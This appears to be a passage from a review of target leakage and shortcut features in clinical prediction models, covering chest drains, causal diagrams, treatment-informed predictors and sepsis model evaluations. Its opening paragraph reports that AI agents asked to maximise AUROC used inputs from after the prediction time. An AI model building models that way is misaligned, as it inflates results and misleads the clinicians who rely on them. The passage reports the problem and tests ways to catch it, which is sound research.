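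Software can check whether each input comes from before the prediction time, and this is becoming more necessary as AI agents build prediction models themselves. Bao and colleagues gave agents an invented dataset covering several hospitals and asked them to maximise AUROC. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra and on a DeepSeek model each chose inputs from after the prediction time in all 10 runs. When the instructions added that the prediction takes place at admission, neither did so in any of 10 runs. A single run with Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the late inputs under both instructions.

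The same instruction worked less well in August 2026, when the researchers tested two older models. An agent running on an earlier DeepSeek model still used late inputs in 9 of 10 runs, and one running on GPT-4o did so in 4 of 10. When a program checked their choices and sent back the violations, neither used late inputs in any of 10 runs. Stating the prediction time is worth doing, but its effect depends on the model, so a team should not rely on it alone. Filtering inputs by name was also unreliable, catching none of the late columns after the researchers relabelled them to sound like admission data. Checking where each column came from still caught them all. That check depends on the origins being recorded correctly, and no independent clinicians have yet confirmed the researchers' time labels.

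### Audits that rank predictors by leakage risk

Because legitimacy is a matter of degree, some 2026 audits rank inputs by risk and measure how the results change as the riskiest are removed. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this for heart attacks in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used 442,067 responses to a 2022 US telephone survey that asks people whether they have ever had a heart attack. They sorted 39 predictors into five overlapping sets before training any models, then trained ten kinds of model on each set.

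With all 39 predictors, every model had an AUROC between 0.890 and 0.894, close to the 0.89 that many earlier papers report. Removing two predictors, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and ever having had a chest CT scan, lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, to between 0.839 and 0.844. Also removing previous stroke lowered it by about 0.008 more. The smallest set, 15 items that people can report without having seen a doctor, gave about 0.82. Since ten very different models all lost nearly the same amount, the earlier scores must have depended more on the choice of inputs than on the modelling.

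Leakage may not account for all of the lost 0.05. Angina can precede a heart attack by years, which is why doctors take it seriously, but the team argues that a model that uses a person's angina is merely "transcribing a record back to itself". The survey does not date these events, so we cannot tell which came first. All 39 answers are available at the interview, so the no-time-machine rule would admit them all. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about what screening is for, and the team accepts that other boundaries are defensible.

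*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a systematic review, scores published studies separately for direct, proxy and temporal leakage. Direct leakage comes from inputs that doctors use to diagnose the disease, such as blood creatinine, and proxy leakage comes from inputs that closely follow the diagnostic criteria. The review concludes that direct and proxy leakage together can produce near-perfect scores even without temporal leakage. *CardioMeta* (2026), which predicts diabetes, hypertension and heart disease, reports results with current diagnostic measurements separately because they answer a different question. It also recommends that papers disclose whether drug indicators are part of both the label and the input.

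### Why a drain passes the rule

Suppose a hospital applies the rule to an image classifier. The only input is the film, so everything visible on it, including the drain, is available when the model reads it. The rule therefore excludes nothing, even when the drain is there only because a doctor diagnosed the pneumothorax the day before.

The X-ray request in the earlier table also passes this check, because it was on the system by 13:40, but the word "pneumothorax" in it is the doctor's own suspicion. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* warned in 2018 that a model reading the whole record might pick up clinicians' initial hypotheses. The model would then confirm that the staff had been consistent without predicting a diagnosis.

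Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. The first is information that becomes available after the prediction time, which developers can exclude by freezing the record at that time. The second is information that was available in time but depends on a judgement clinicians had already made, such as an unplanned blood test or a request for a specialist. Correct timestamps don't solve the second problem, and deleting the orders may not either, because a worried nurse may also measure the patient's pulse more often.

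Records of staff activity can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and these records, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. They performed almost as well as published models that used the full record. Such a model can help a hospital forecast how many beds it will need, but it is much less useful to the staff whose activity it relies on.

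The idea behind the rule can still help with images if the hospital uses it to choose test films. If a model is meant to read the first film after arrival, the test should contain only first films. Few of these will show a drain, though some patients will arrive with one, for example on transfer from another hospital. A high score on films from the whole stay would not be evidence that the model reads first films well.

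If the aim is to find patients whom staff have missed, the films need to have been taken before the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing in advance an observable event, such as the first documented suspicion or the first relevant test order, to represent when staff recognized the condition, then testing only on predictions made before it. They also suggest repeating the analysis with other events. Researchers have run tests of this kind for sepsis, using the first signs of treatment as the event.

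The cut-off is hard to choose for pneumothorax because a doctor who requests a film to look for one already suspects it. Using suspicion as the cut-off would exclude many of the films the model is supposed to read. A better cut-off is the first report that mentions a pneumothorax, or the drain order if that came earlier. A doctor may notice a pneumothorax before writing it down, so the test can only show that the model detected it before it was recorded.

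### Cadence, perspective and applicability

Davis and colleagues propose judging leakage by the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. They use real clinical models to illustrate both appropriate and inappropriate leakage, so in their view the presence of outcome information does not alone determine whether a model is acceptable. Applying these criteria to drains and similar markers shows differences that the timing rule misses.

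Cadence here means when and how often the model makes a prediction. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao et al., 2025) describes hospital systems that request a prediction every 24 hours, or whenever a new laboratory result arrives. A catheter model that runs daily can use the number of days the catheter has been in so far, while one that runs at insertion cannot. But the more often a model runs, the more its later predictions draw on how staff responded to the patient's condition. If a pneumothorax model reads every film from a stay, most of the films will show the drain, and an average over them will mostly reflect patients already under treatment.

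Even when the timing is the same, the drain's status depends on perspective, meaning who is using the prediction. The drain is appropriate leakage for a research office searching its archive, but it is useless to the doctor who inserted it.

Whether a prediction applies to a patient can change during a hospital stay. An alert for undiagnosed pneumothorax applies when a patient arrives, but no longer applies to the same lung once staff have found the air and put in a drain. The hospital should then stop showing the alert for that side, or switch to a model built to answer what chest ward staff need to know. The alert's test data should also leave out films taken after the diagnosis, even though the full images were available at prediction time.

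## Whether the link between marker and disease holds elsewhere

A drain that is on the film when the model runs can still mislead, because the link between drains and pneumothorax varies between hospitals. Doctors at one hospital may drain nearly every pneumothorax they find. At another, they may only monitor the small ones, and most drains on the films may belong to patients recovering from heart surgery. A model trained at the first hospital would give drains too much weight at the second. A diagram of how the drain came to be there helps in judging how serious this risk is.

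### Drawing the diagram

A causal diagram names the relevant facts about a patient and has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the drain, the core of the diagram is a short chain:

pneumothorax → suspicion → drain

Air around the lung causes symptoms or shows on an X-ray, and a doctor who suspects a pneumothorax inserts a tube. Every treatment marker depends on a human decision like this one, which links the disease to the marker. A fuller diagram would include more causal influences, most of which can differ between hospitals.

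| Arrow | What it stands for | Why it may differ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax → suspicion | Symptoms or a film lead a doctor to suspect air | Hospitals that do more CT scans find smaller pneumothoraces |
| Suspicion → drain | The doctor decides to insert a tube | Some doctors watch small pneumothoraces or draw the air off with a needle |
| Fluid or chest surgery → drain | Staff insert a tube for another reason | A heart surgery unit has many such patients |
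| Treatment policy → drain | Local habits and rules decide who gets a tube and for how long | Policies vary between hospitals and over the years |
| Drain → later air | The tube removes the air | Staff may take tubes out soon after the lung re-expands or wait for days |

Air leads staff to insert a drain, and the drain then removes the air, but a causal diagram cannot contain a loop. Treating each day's air as a separate variable avoids the loop. Monday's air leads to suspicion and then to the drain, and both Monday's air and the drain affect Tuesday's air. A drain on Tuesday's film is therefore linked to Tuesday's air in two ways. It shows that there was air on Monday, which makes air on Tuesday more likely, but it has also been removing that air, which makes air on Tuesday less likely. The balance depends on how long staff leave drains in. If a hospital removes them within hours of the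 lung re-expanding, most of its films with a drain will still show air, but many will not at a hospital that inserts drains in exactly the same patients and waits two more days to remove them.

Two facts tend to occur together when an open path connects them. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point, and it is usually open unless the analysis holds a fact in the middle fixed. The exception is a path through a fact that two arrows point into, such as the drain in "pneumothorax → drain ← fluid". That path is closed until the analysis is limited to patients with drains. Pneumothorax and fluid might be unrelated across the hospital, but among patients with drains, seeing fluid makes a pneumothorax less likely because the fluid already explains the drain. A model that recognises fluid could learn to treat the drain as weaker evidence of pneumothorax when fluid is present.

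### What makes a feature a shortcut

*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) uses these diagrams to define a shortcut. A feature is a shortcut if at least one open path between it and the target condition is not conserved from the settings where developers trained the model to those where staff will use it. If every open path is conserved, the feature is sound. A feature with no open path, such as the number of ribs when diagnosing COVID-19, is irrelevant, and a model will discard it given enough data.

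Bellamy and colleagues' main example is a model trained on chest films from four hospitals to detect COVID-19. Some of the hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each prints its own watermark in the corner of the film, so the watermark predicts the disease. A fifth hospital prints no watermark, so the model can't use it there. Cloudy patches in the lung also predict the disease, and they should do so at any hospital because the infection causes them. Since both features correlate with the label in the training films, Bellamy and colleagues conclude that working out which link will hold elsewhere takes knowledge of causes.

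They also point out that a shortcut can be an effect of the disease, share a cause with it, or be a cause of it. Chest films have examples of all three. A drain is an effect of a pneumothorax. A neck collar shares a cause with one, because the same accident can lead to both. A catheter may be the cause, because it can puncture the lung when a doctor passes it into a large vein near the heart. This last link would weaken at a hospital where doctors were better at placing catheters.

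Under this definition, a treatment marker is not disqualified for being an effect of the disease, since lung patches are effects too. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a simplified diagram of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. Two groups of patients differ in skin tone, which changes how one of the symptoms looks. A model that uses only the causes works equally well in both groups. If the other symptom looks the same in both groups, adding it to the model keeps the model just as stable and may improve its predictions.

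The other consequence is that whether a drain is a shortcut depends on where staff will use the model. If they use it at the hospital where it was trained, under the same treatment policy, the link between drain and disease still holds. The model could still fail for the reasons covered in earlier sections, for instance if its users want to find undiagnosed patients.

The definition is harder to apply to drains than to watermarks because Bellamy and colleagues, who call their classification qualitative and informal, did not say how much a path may change and still count as conserved. A watermark can be entirely absent at a new hospital, but every hospital uses drains for pneumothorax and only the strength of the link varies, so that strength has to be measured.

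### Two invented hospitals

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each have 1,000 films, 100 of which show a pneumothorax. At hospital A, doctors drain most pneumothoraces and rarely use drains for anything else. At hospital B, doctors treat many pneumothoraces without a drain, and a surgical unit uses drains to remove fluid.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Drains among the 100 films with a pneumothorax | 80 | 30 |
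| Drains among the 900 other films | 45 | 90 |
| Likelihood ratio of a drain | 16 | 3 |
| Drained patients who have a pneumothorax | 80 of 125 (64%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| Undrained patients who have a pneumothorax | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 70 of 880 (8.0%) |
| AUROC of a program that looks only for the drain | 0.875 | 0.60 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a sign is in patients with the disease as in those without it. For the drain, it is 80% divided by 5%, or 16, at hospital A and 30% divided by 10%, or 3, at hospital B. Multiplying the initial odds of disease by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the drain. Both hospitals start with odds of 1 to 9. A drain raises them to 16 to 9 at hospital A, a probability of 64%, and to 3 to 9 at hospital B, a probability of 25%.

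A program that learned these probabilities at hospital A would give each of the 120 drained patients at hospital B a 64% chance of pneumothorax. It would therefore predict about 77 cases among them, when there are only 30. It would give each of the 880 undrained patients a 2.3% chance and predict about 20 cases, when there are 70. The second error is more dangerous because those 70 patients have no drain and some may be undiagnosed. A real classifier also uses the appearance of the lungs, so its errors would be smaller but in the same direction.

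At hospital B, the drain is a shortcut for the program from hospital A, but it is still evidence. A program trained at hospital B would correctly learn that a drain triples the odds there. Clinicians also consider how a patient has been cared for, and a radiologist who moved from A to B might adjust within weeks, but a fixed program cannot.

The share of drained patients who have the disease is not enough to compare hospitals, because it also depends on how common the disease is. A hospital C could treat patients exactly as hospital A does but see far fewer pneumothoraces, 20 in 1,000 films. If 16 of those 20 patients (80%) and 49 of the other 980 (5%) have drains, the likelihood ratio is still 16, yet only 16 of the 65 drained patients, again about 25%, have a pneumothorax. The link between drain and disease is the same as at hospital A, and only the frequency of the disease differs. Adjusting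 the program's starting odds would therefore fix its output at hospital C but not at hospital B.

Anyone with labelled films from the new hospital can measure the link directly by counting how often the marker appears in films with and without the disease. The films should be drawn in the same way as those the model will read. A small sample is enough when the difference between hospitals is large. If the true share of drains among pneumothorax films is 30%, a random sample of 50 such films will usually show a share between 17% and 43%, which is enough to rule out the 80% of hospital A.

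The numbers in this example are invented, but the mechanism is real. Kina and Petersen's DenseNet fell from an AUROC of 0.995 to 0.23 when they reversed the link between drain and disease, a harsher test than any hospital would present. They attribute the drop to how common the disease was among patients with and without drains, because ordinary training fits a classifier's scores to those frequencies in the training films. When they tested a classifier on films where the disease was equally common in both groups, its scores were too high for patients with drains and too low for those without, as at hospital B.

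### When the link differs between men and women

The link can also vary within one set of films. Several studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed unequally for men and women, and the gap persisted when the training films included equal numbers of each. Researchers had looked for an anatomical explanation and had dismissed breast shadows as a factor. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) identified chest drains as a more likely explanation.

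Researchers grouped the chest X-rays on which a classifier did especially well or badly and looked at what the X-rays in each group had in common. They also compared the classifier's scores for X-rays with and without chest drains. The classifier gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays that showed a drain, in both collections, in both sexes, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

The groups fit this less well. A classifier that relies on drains should do badly on films with a pneumothorax and no drain, and on films with a drain and no pneumothorax. But the team reported that drains were more common than average among the badly scored films with pneumothorax and less common than average among the badly scored films without it. The scores are more direct evidence that the classifier relies on drains.

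How often drains appeared also differed by sex. In 972 CheXpert films with drain labels, 50.5% of men and 50.2% of women with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without one. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 2.2 for men and 3.4 for women, so a drain is weaker evidence of pneumothorax in a man. In CXR-14, the sexes differed among patients who had a pneumothorax, with drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women.

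Olesen and colleagues then compared the AUROC for men and women on CheXpert. The gap was statistically significant when drains occurred at their natural frequency (p < 0.001), but not in a test set where men and women had drains equally often (p > 0.1). The team concluded that reliance on drains causes most of the gap. That is plausible, but a non-significant result in a small labelled set does not show that the gap is zero, and the team noted that differences in other illnesses could also contribute.

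The drain labels came partly from non-experts, and earlier annotators had discarded films they disagreed about. The team also warned that its share of drains in CXR-14 differed greatly from earlier work. It found drains in less than half of the pneumothorax films, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found them in 80% of those in their test set. Different labellers and a different choice of films may explain the gap, but a likelihood ratio for a particular hospital is better based on a count of drains there than on a figure from elsewhere.

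### Whether to use only causes of the disease

Training models only on causes of the disease may seem safer than using effects such as drains, whose link to the disease can change. The theory is that the mechanism by which causes produce a disease should stay the same everywhere, even when the causes become more or less common. Under that assumption, a model built on all the direct causes has the best worst-case performance under arbitrarily large changes in its inputs.

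Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the advice on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they used published research to sort the inputs by their causal relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education and former smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", since diabetes may also change how people eat. They trained models on each set of inputs and tested them on a group of people absent from the training data, such as those with a different type of insurance.

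Models that used every input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, on both familiar and new groups. Methods designed to find causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the selected causes. In 7 tasks, the models restricted to causes did little more than always predict the more common answer.

The result most relevant to drains comes from the five tasks with inputs that were effects of the target. Used alone, these inputs predicted no better than a constant guess on familiar groups, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on new ones. But adding them to the causes improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks. An effect that is unsafe as a model's only evidence can therefore still be useful alongside other evidence.

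This is strong evidence against a general rule, but weaker evidence about treatment markers. The data were tables, not images, the new groups differed mainly in who the people were, and no task was set up to test a change in treatment policy. Nastl and Hardt suggest an explanation for the results. If each new group contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor for one group is also the best for another. Hospitals A and B do not meet that condition. A drained patient has a 64% chance of pneumothorax at one and 25% at the other, so the best yes-or-no answer for the same patient changes.

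Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer another explanation, that important causes are often missing from the data. In one simulation, a hidden factor differed between settings, and a model that ignored it learned that the outcome fell as an input rose, although the two rose together within every setting. Adding an input that carried information about the hidden factor largely repaired the model. A drain could play that role, since it may reflect how ill a patient is in ways that the film does not show. They also prove that under such shifts a model must learn relationships specific to each setting. For the invented hospitals, that would mean telling the model which hospital a film comes from, so that it can apply a ratio of 16 at one and 3 at the other.

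Knowledge of causes helps most when settings differ greatly. Kostin and colleagues studied this mathematically for linear models, where a developer has plenty of data from an old setting, a few labelled cases from a new one, and several candidate sets of inputs that might be stable. If Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and the next in the new setting, the number of labelled cases needed to pick the best one reliably is proportional to 1/Δ, and no algorithm can do it reliably with fewer. A change of policy as large as the one between hospitals A and B should create a large Δ, so a modest sample could show whether to keep the drain. When Δ is small, more cases are needed, but choosing the second-best set adds little error.

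The advice to use only causes has a simpler problem in diagnosis. Injury, smoking and medical procedures can cause a pneumothorax, but a chest film shows little of these. A model restricted to causes would have to ignore the air around the lung that defines the condition.

A more moderate approach is to reduce the model's reliance on the drain and leave the rest of the film unchanged. Zhao and colleagues retrained their classifier this way, and the partial correlation between its score and the presence of a drain, controlling for pneumothorax, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The AUROC on films without drains rose in every group they tested, including groups from outside hospitals, as one would expect if the original classifier had relied on a link between drains and pneumothorax that did not hold elsewhere. However, this comparison covers only films without drains, where a model loses nothing by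 ignoring them. The guidance for users states that the model is not validated for patients who already have a drain. The model found 55% of the pneumothoraces in that group, compared with 68% on films without a drain.

### When the prediction guides the treatment

So far the model's only task has been to diagnose the patient. New problems arise when staff use its output to decide on the treatment that left the marker.

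van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, give an example from PREDICT, a model that estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It comes from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes drugs to lower blood pressure. Consider a 75-year-old woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes these drugs. With a cholesterol ratio of 3.5, the model puts her risk at 15%. If someone changes only the answer about the drugs to "no", the risk falls to 11%.

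It would be a serious mistake to conclude that she should stop taking the drugs. The model has no input for an earlier diagnosis of hypertension. That diagnosis leads doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raises the risk of heart disease, so the drugs stand in for it. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment distorts its apparent effect. The prescription may be good evidence about a woman who takes the drugs, and 15% may be about right for her, but it is an error to read 11% as her risk without them. The mistake is easier to see with the tube than with a list of drugs. Erasing the tube from a film at hospital A might cut a program's estimate from 64% to 2.3%, but pulling the tube out of the patient would not cure the disease.

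Leaving the treatment out of the inputs does not solve the problem. If developers train only on people who do not take the drugs, the model will again give the woman about 11%, because those people are healthier in ways the inputs don't record. If developers ignore treatment, the model estimates what van Geloven and colleagues call risk "under current care". That estimate holds only while doctors keep treating patients as they did in the training data.

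A well-known pneumonia model, built to find patients with a low risk of death who could safely stay at home, rated patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment had kept them alive. Sending them home because of the prediction would have removed the treatment that made their risk low. Nastl and Hardt name this case as one where causal methods may do better than using every input, because using the model as planned would change how patients are treated.

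Such mismatches are common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should receive it. They want developers to state which treatment the model is meant to inform, how doctors assigned that treatment in the training data, and under what treatment conditions the prediction holds. A model meant to guide a treatment choice should estimate the patient's risk both with and without the treatment, which requires a randomised trial or careful adjustment for the reasons behind past decisions.

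### Predictions that make themselves true

Once staff act on a model, their actions change the data that people later use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. It then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it helps.

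A hypothetical example shows how a routine check that tracks only AUROC would miss the harm and report an improvement. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Sixty of those with slow tumours survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. While patients with fast tumours receive radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. When they stop receiving it, 20 more of them die, and the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

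Conversely, if doctors give an effective preventive treatment to patients whom a model rates as high risk, fewer of those patients fall ill. The model then becomes worse at distinguishing patients who fall ill from those who don't, and the hospital might withdraw it because of a decline that its own success caused.

Checking calibration, or whether predicted risks match observed frequencies, is more informative. In the example, the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after staff start using it, then for every type of patient either treatment did not change or the change did not affect outcomes. Poor calibration afterwards shows that something changed, but not whether patients benefited.

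Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real treatment policies are seldom so uniform. The team's preferred test, which does not depend on these assumptions, is to give the model to some caregivers at random and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

A pneumothorax alert could change how strongly a drain indicates pneumothorax in a similar way. Suppose hospital B installs an alert that ignores tubes. Staff find more pneumothoraces early and decide to drain 40 that they would previously have missed or left alone. Drains now appear on 70 of the 100 pneumothorax films and still on 90 of the other 900. The likelihood ratio has risen from 3 to 7, and the share of drained patients with a pneumothorax from 25% to 44%. Any other model at the hospital that learned the old link now gives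 a drain too little weight, although the patients and the disease are the same.

The diagram now has an arrow from the alert to suspicion. If developers later train a new model on these films, some of the drains in them will be there because of the alert, so the new model will partly learn to repeat the old one's output. The hospital should record when each alert went live and which patients it flagged, and count the drains again afterwards.

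## What the model adds to what clinicians already know

A drain can be useless as evidence to the doctor who inserted it, even if it is on the film when the model runs and means the same thing at every hospital. At hospital A, one of the two invented hospitals, a drain raises the chance of a pneumothorax from 10% to 64%. But the doctor who inserted the drain already saw the air on an earlier film and learns nothing from a score of 64%.

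That doctor cares about the model's added value, meaning how much it improves on what the doctor already knows at prediction time. For a treatment marker, the simplest measure is how much better P(disease | marker, image) predicts disease than P(disease | marker). The second term is the probability of disease given only whether the marker is present, and the first also uses the rest of the image.

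At hospital A, the probability of pneumothorax is 64% for patients with a drain and 2.3% for those without one. A model that outputs only these two scores adds no value for any patient. Suppose instead that a model detects a thin rim of air on a film without a drain, and that among undrained patients this sign is 20 times as common in those with a pneumothorax. The odds rise from 20 to 855 to 400 to 855, a probability of 32%. That gain of about 30 percentage points comes from the lung's appearance on the film, and it might get an unread film read sooner.

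Comparing the model with the marker alone is a lenient test, because the doctor usually knows more than whether the patient has a drain. A model can improve on the marker and still add no useful information for a doctor who has seen yesterday's X-ray.

### How much of an AUROC the drain can supply

The drain-only program at hospital A has an AUROC of (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875. This is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has a pneumothorax and one who doesn't, that the program ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. In 76% of pairs (0.80 × 0.95), only the patient with the pneumothorax has a drain, so the ranking is correct. In 23%, both patients or neither have a drain, so their scores tie. In the last 1%, only the patient without a pneumothorax has a drain, so the ranking is wrong. Adding 0.76 and half of 0.23 gives 0.875. Among patients without a drain, every film gets the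 same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The overall AUROC depends little on patients whom staff may have missed, because pairs in which neither patient has a drain make up only 19% of the total. If the drain detector also learned to read lungs well enough to reach 0.80 on those pairs, and nothing else changed, its overall AUROC would rise only from 0.875 to 0.932. A model that ignored drains and ranked 85% of every kind of pair correctly would score 0.85 overall, which is lower than the drain detector's score, but it would be far more useful for an emergency queue.

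### Predicting outcomes from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, built something like the drain-only program for whole hospitals. Their study, which Yang and colleagues cite, covers 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They used billing records, which list what staff did but not what they found. For a patient with a heart attack, the first day's charges might include an ECG, two troponin tests (troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), aspirin and a monitored bed.

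The fullest models used the patient's demographic details, the circumstances of admission and all charges through the first calendar day. The team compared them with published models that another group had trained on complete electronic records.

| Outcome | AUROC, billing records | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

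According to *Behind the paper*, the team's summary of the work, the billing models had about 120 pieces of information per patient, compared with about 217,000 for the full-record models.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call these results close, which is fair for length of stay but overstated for death, where the billing model ranks 11% of pairs wrongly and the full-record model 5%. The comparison is also indirect, because the full-record models used data from two hospitals and different patients. They had some advantages, such as a full 24 hours of data, whereas the billing model had only half an hour of charges for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. However, age, insurance and type of admission supplied most of the billing models' signal, so clinicians' suspicions account for only part of those models' success.

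The paper's central distinction is between clinician-initiated data, which exist because a clinician chose to act, and data that do not depend on such a choice. A test order and its result can belong to different categories. A doctor who orders a blood count in the middle of the night is probably worried, so the order is clinician-initiated, but the result measures the patient's body no matter who ordered it. A routine daily blood count reflects no particular worry. Whether worry prompted a test can matter more than the result. In earlier research cited in the paper, patients with abnormal white cell counts were, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients whose counts were normal but came from a test at an unusual hour.

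A model that learns from clinical orders can mislead the doctor who placed them. Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still rate the patient as high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why, which changes the pattern of care that the model learned from.

The team concludes that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should first outperform the billing figures, and that developers should show the improvement comes from data about the patient's body. They also suggest comparing a model of clinicians' actions with one that uses the patient's data directly. If the doctors' actions after a lung scan imply low risk, but a model that reads the scan predicts high risk, either the model or the doctor has probably misread the scan, and someone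 should look at it again.

### From prognosis to diagnosis

Death, long stays and readmission are prognostic outcomes, so the lesson should be applied with care to a diagnostic model such as a pneumothorax classifier. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that an illness is generally the same whatever the doctor believes, while a prognosis assumes a certain standard of care. Doctors also partly determine the length of a stay, since they choose the day of discharge. The figure of 0.89 therefore does not show how well clinicians' actions would predict a diagnosis.

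The warning about repeating clinicians' suspicions applies even more strongly to diagnosis. A doctor who has ordered a scan and a blood culture may have no clear idea whether the patient's risk of death is 3% or 12%, so a model that adds up the whole team's actions could help. But a doctor who has put in a drain for a pneumothorax has already diagnosed the condition that the classifier is meant to detect.

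Image models have one advantage over models that use billing records, which is that a chest film shows the lungs. A model can therefore, in principle, learn to read the lung and disregard the drain. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues list raw images among the data that could prove a genuine improvement, and their summary describes imaging as a direct representation of the patient's physiology. Chest drains are a counterexample to that description, because a single film can show both the air around the lung and the drain a clinician inserted to remove it.

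### Sepsis warnings before treatment

A sepsis warning is partly a diagnosis and partly a forecast. Hospitals buy these warnings to start treatment sooner, so a warning adds little once staff suspect sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, on that basis. The model calculated a score every 20 minutes. The researchers took each patient's highest score in 77,582 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and repeated the analysis with fewer and fewer predictions.

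| Predictions included | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to judge how severe an infection is. In 85% of the sepsis admissions, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. When a warning could have given staff new information, the model did no better than chance.

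More than half of the drop in the model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 may come from having less data at an earlier and harder stage, rather than from losing information that came from clinicians. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no orders among its inputs, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Yang and colleagues note more generally that cutting off predictions at a certain event changes which patients and time spans are tested, so the difference cannot measure the clinicians' contribution. The 0.47 is still the relevant figure for a hospital that wants early warnings.

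Other hospitals had similar results with the same version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the median time between the alert and the onset of sepsis was 0 minutes in two county emergency departments in 2023.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records, and it does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, where the old version had fallen to 0.47, the new one fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

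This looks like real added value, but the alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the orders that made patients count as sepsis cases. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. A harder problem is that the Sepsis-3 label depends on treatment, so the evaluation does not credit the model for finding patients whom staff missed altogether, the ones it could have helped most.

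Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the first problem by hiding the scores from staff. In 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, the new version had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. Using only predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic made no difference. Using only those made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with the team's summary that performance did not degrade, but raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.24 to 0.38. This cutoff probably left a different group of patients, with a larger share of sepsis cases, which is the difficulty Yang and colleagues describe.

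The model's AUROC of 0.89 is also high in large part because many of the comparisons are easy. About two thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and those visits included only 374 of the 5,832 sepsis cases. Predicting sepsis only from whether the patient was admitted would give an AUROC of about 0.82. That prediction could not be used in practice, because staff often decide on admission after the model has run, and sometimes because of the sepsis. But the calculation explains why the model's AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, where doctors had already sent home most of the obviously healthy people.

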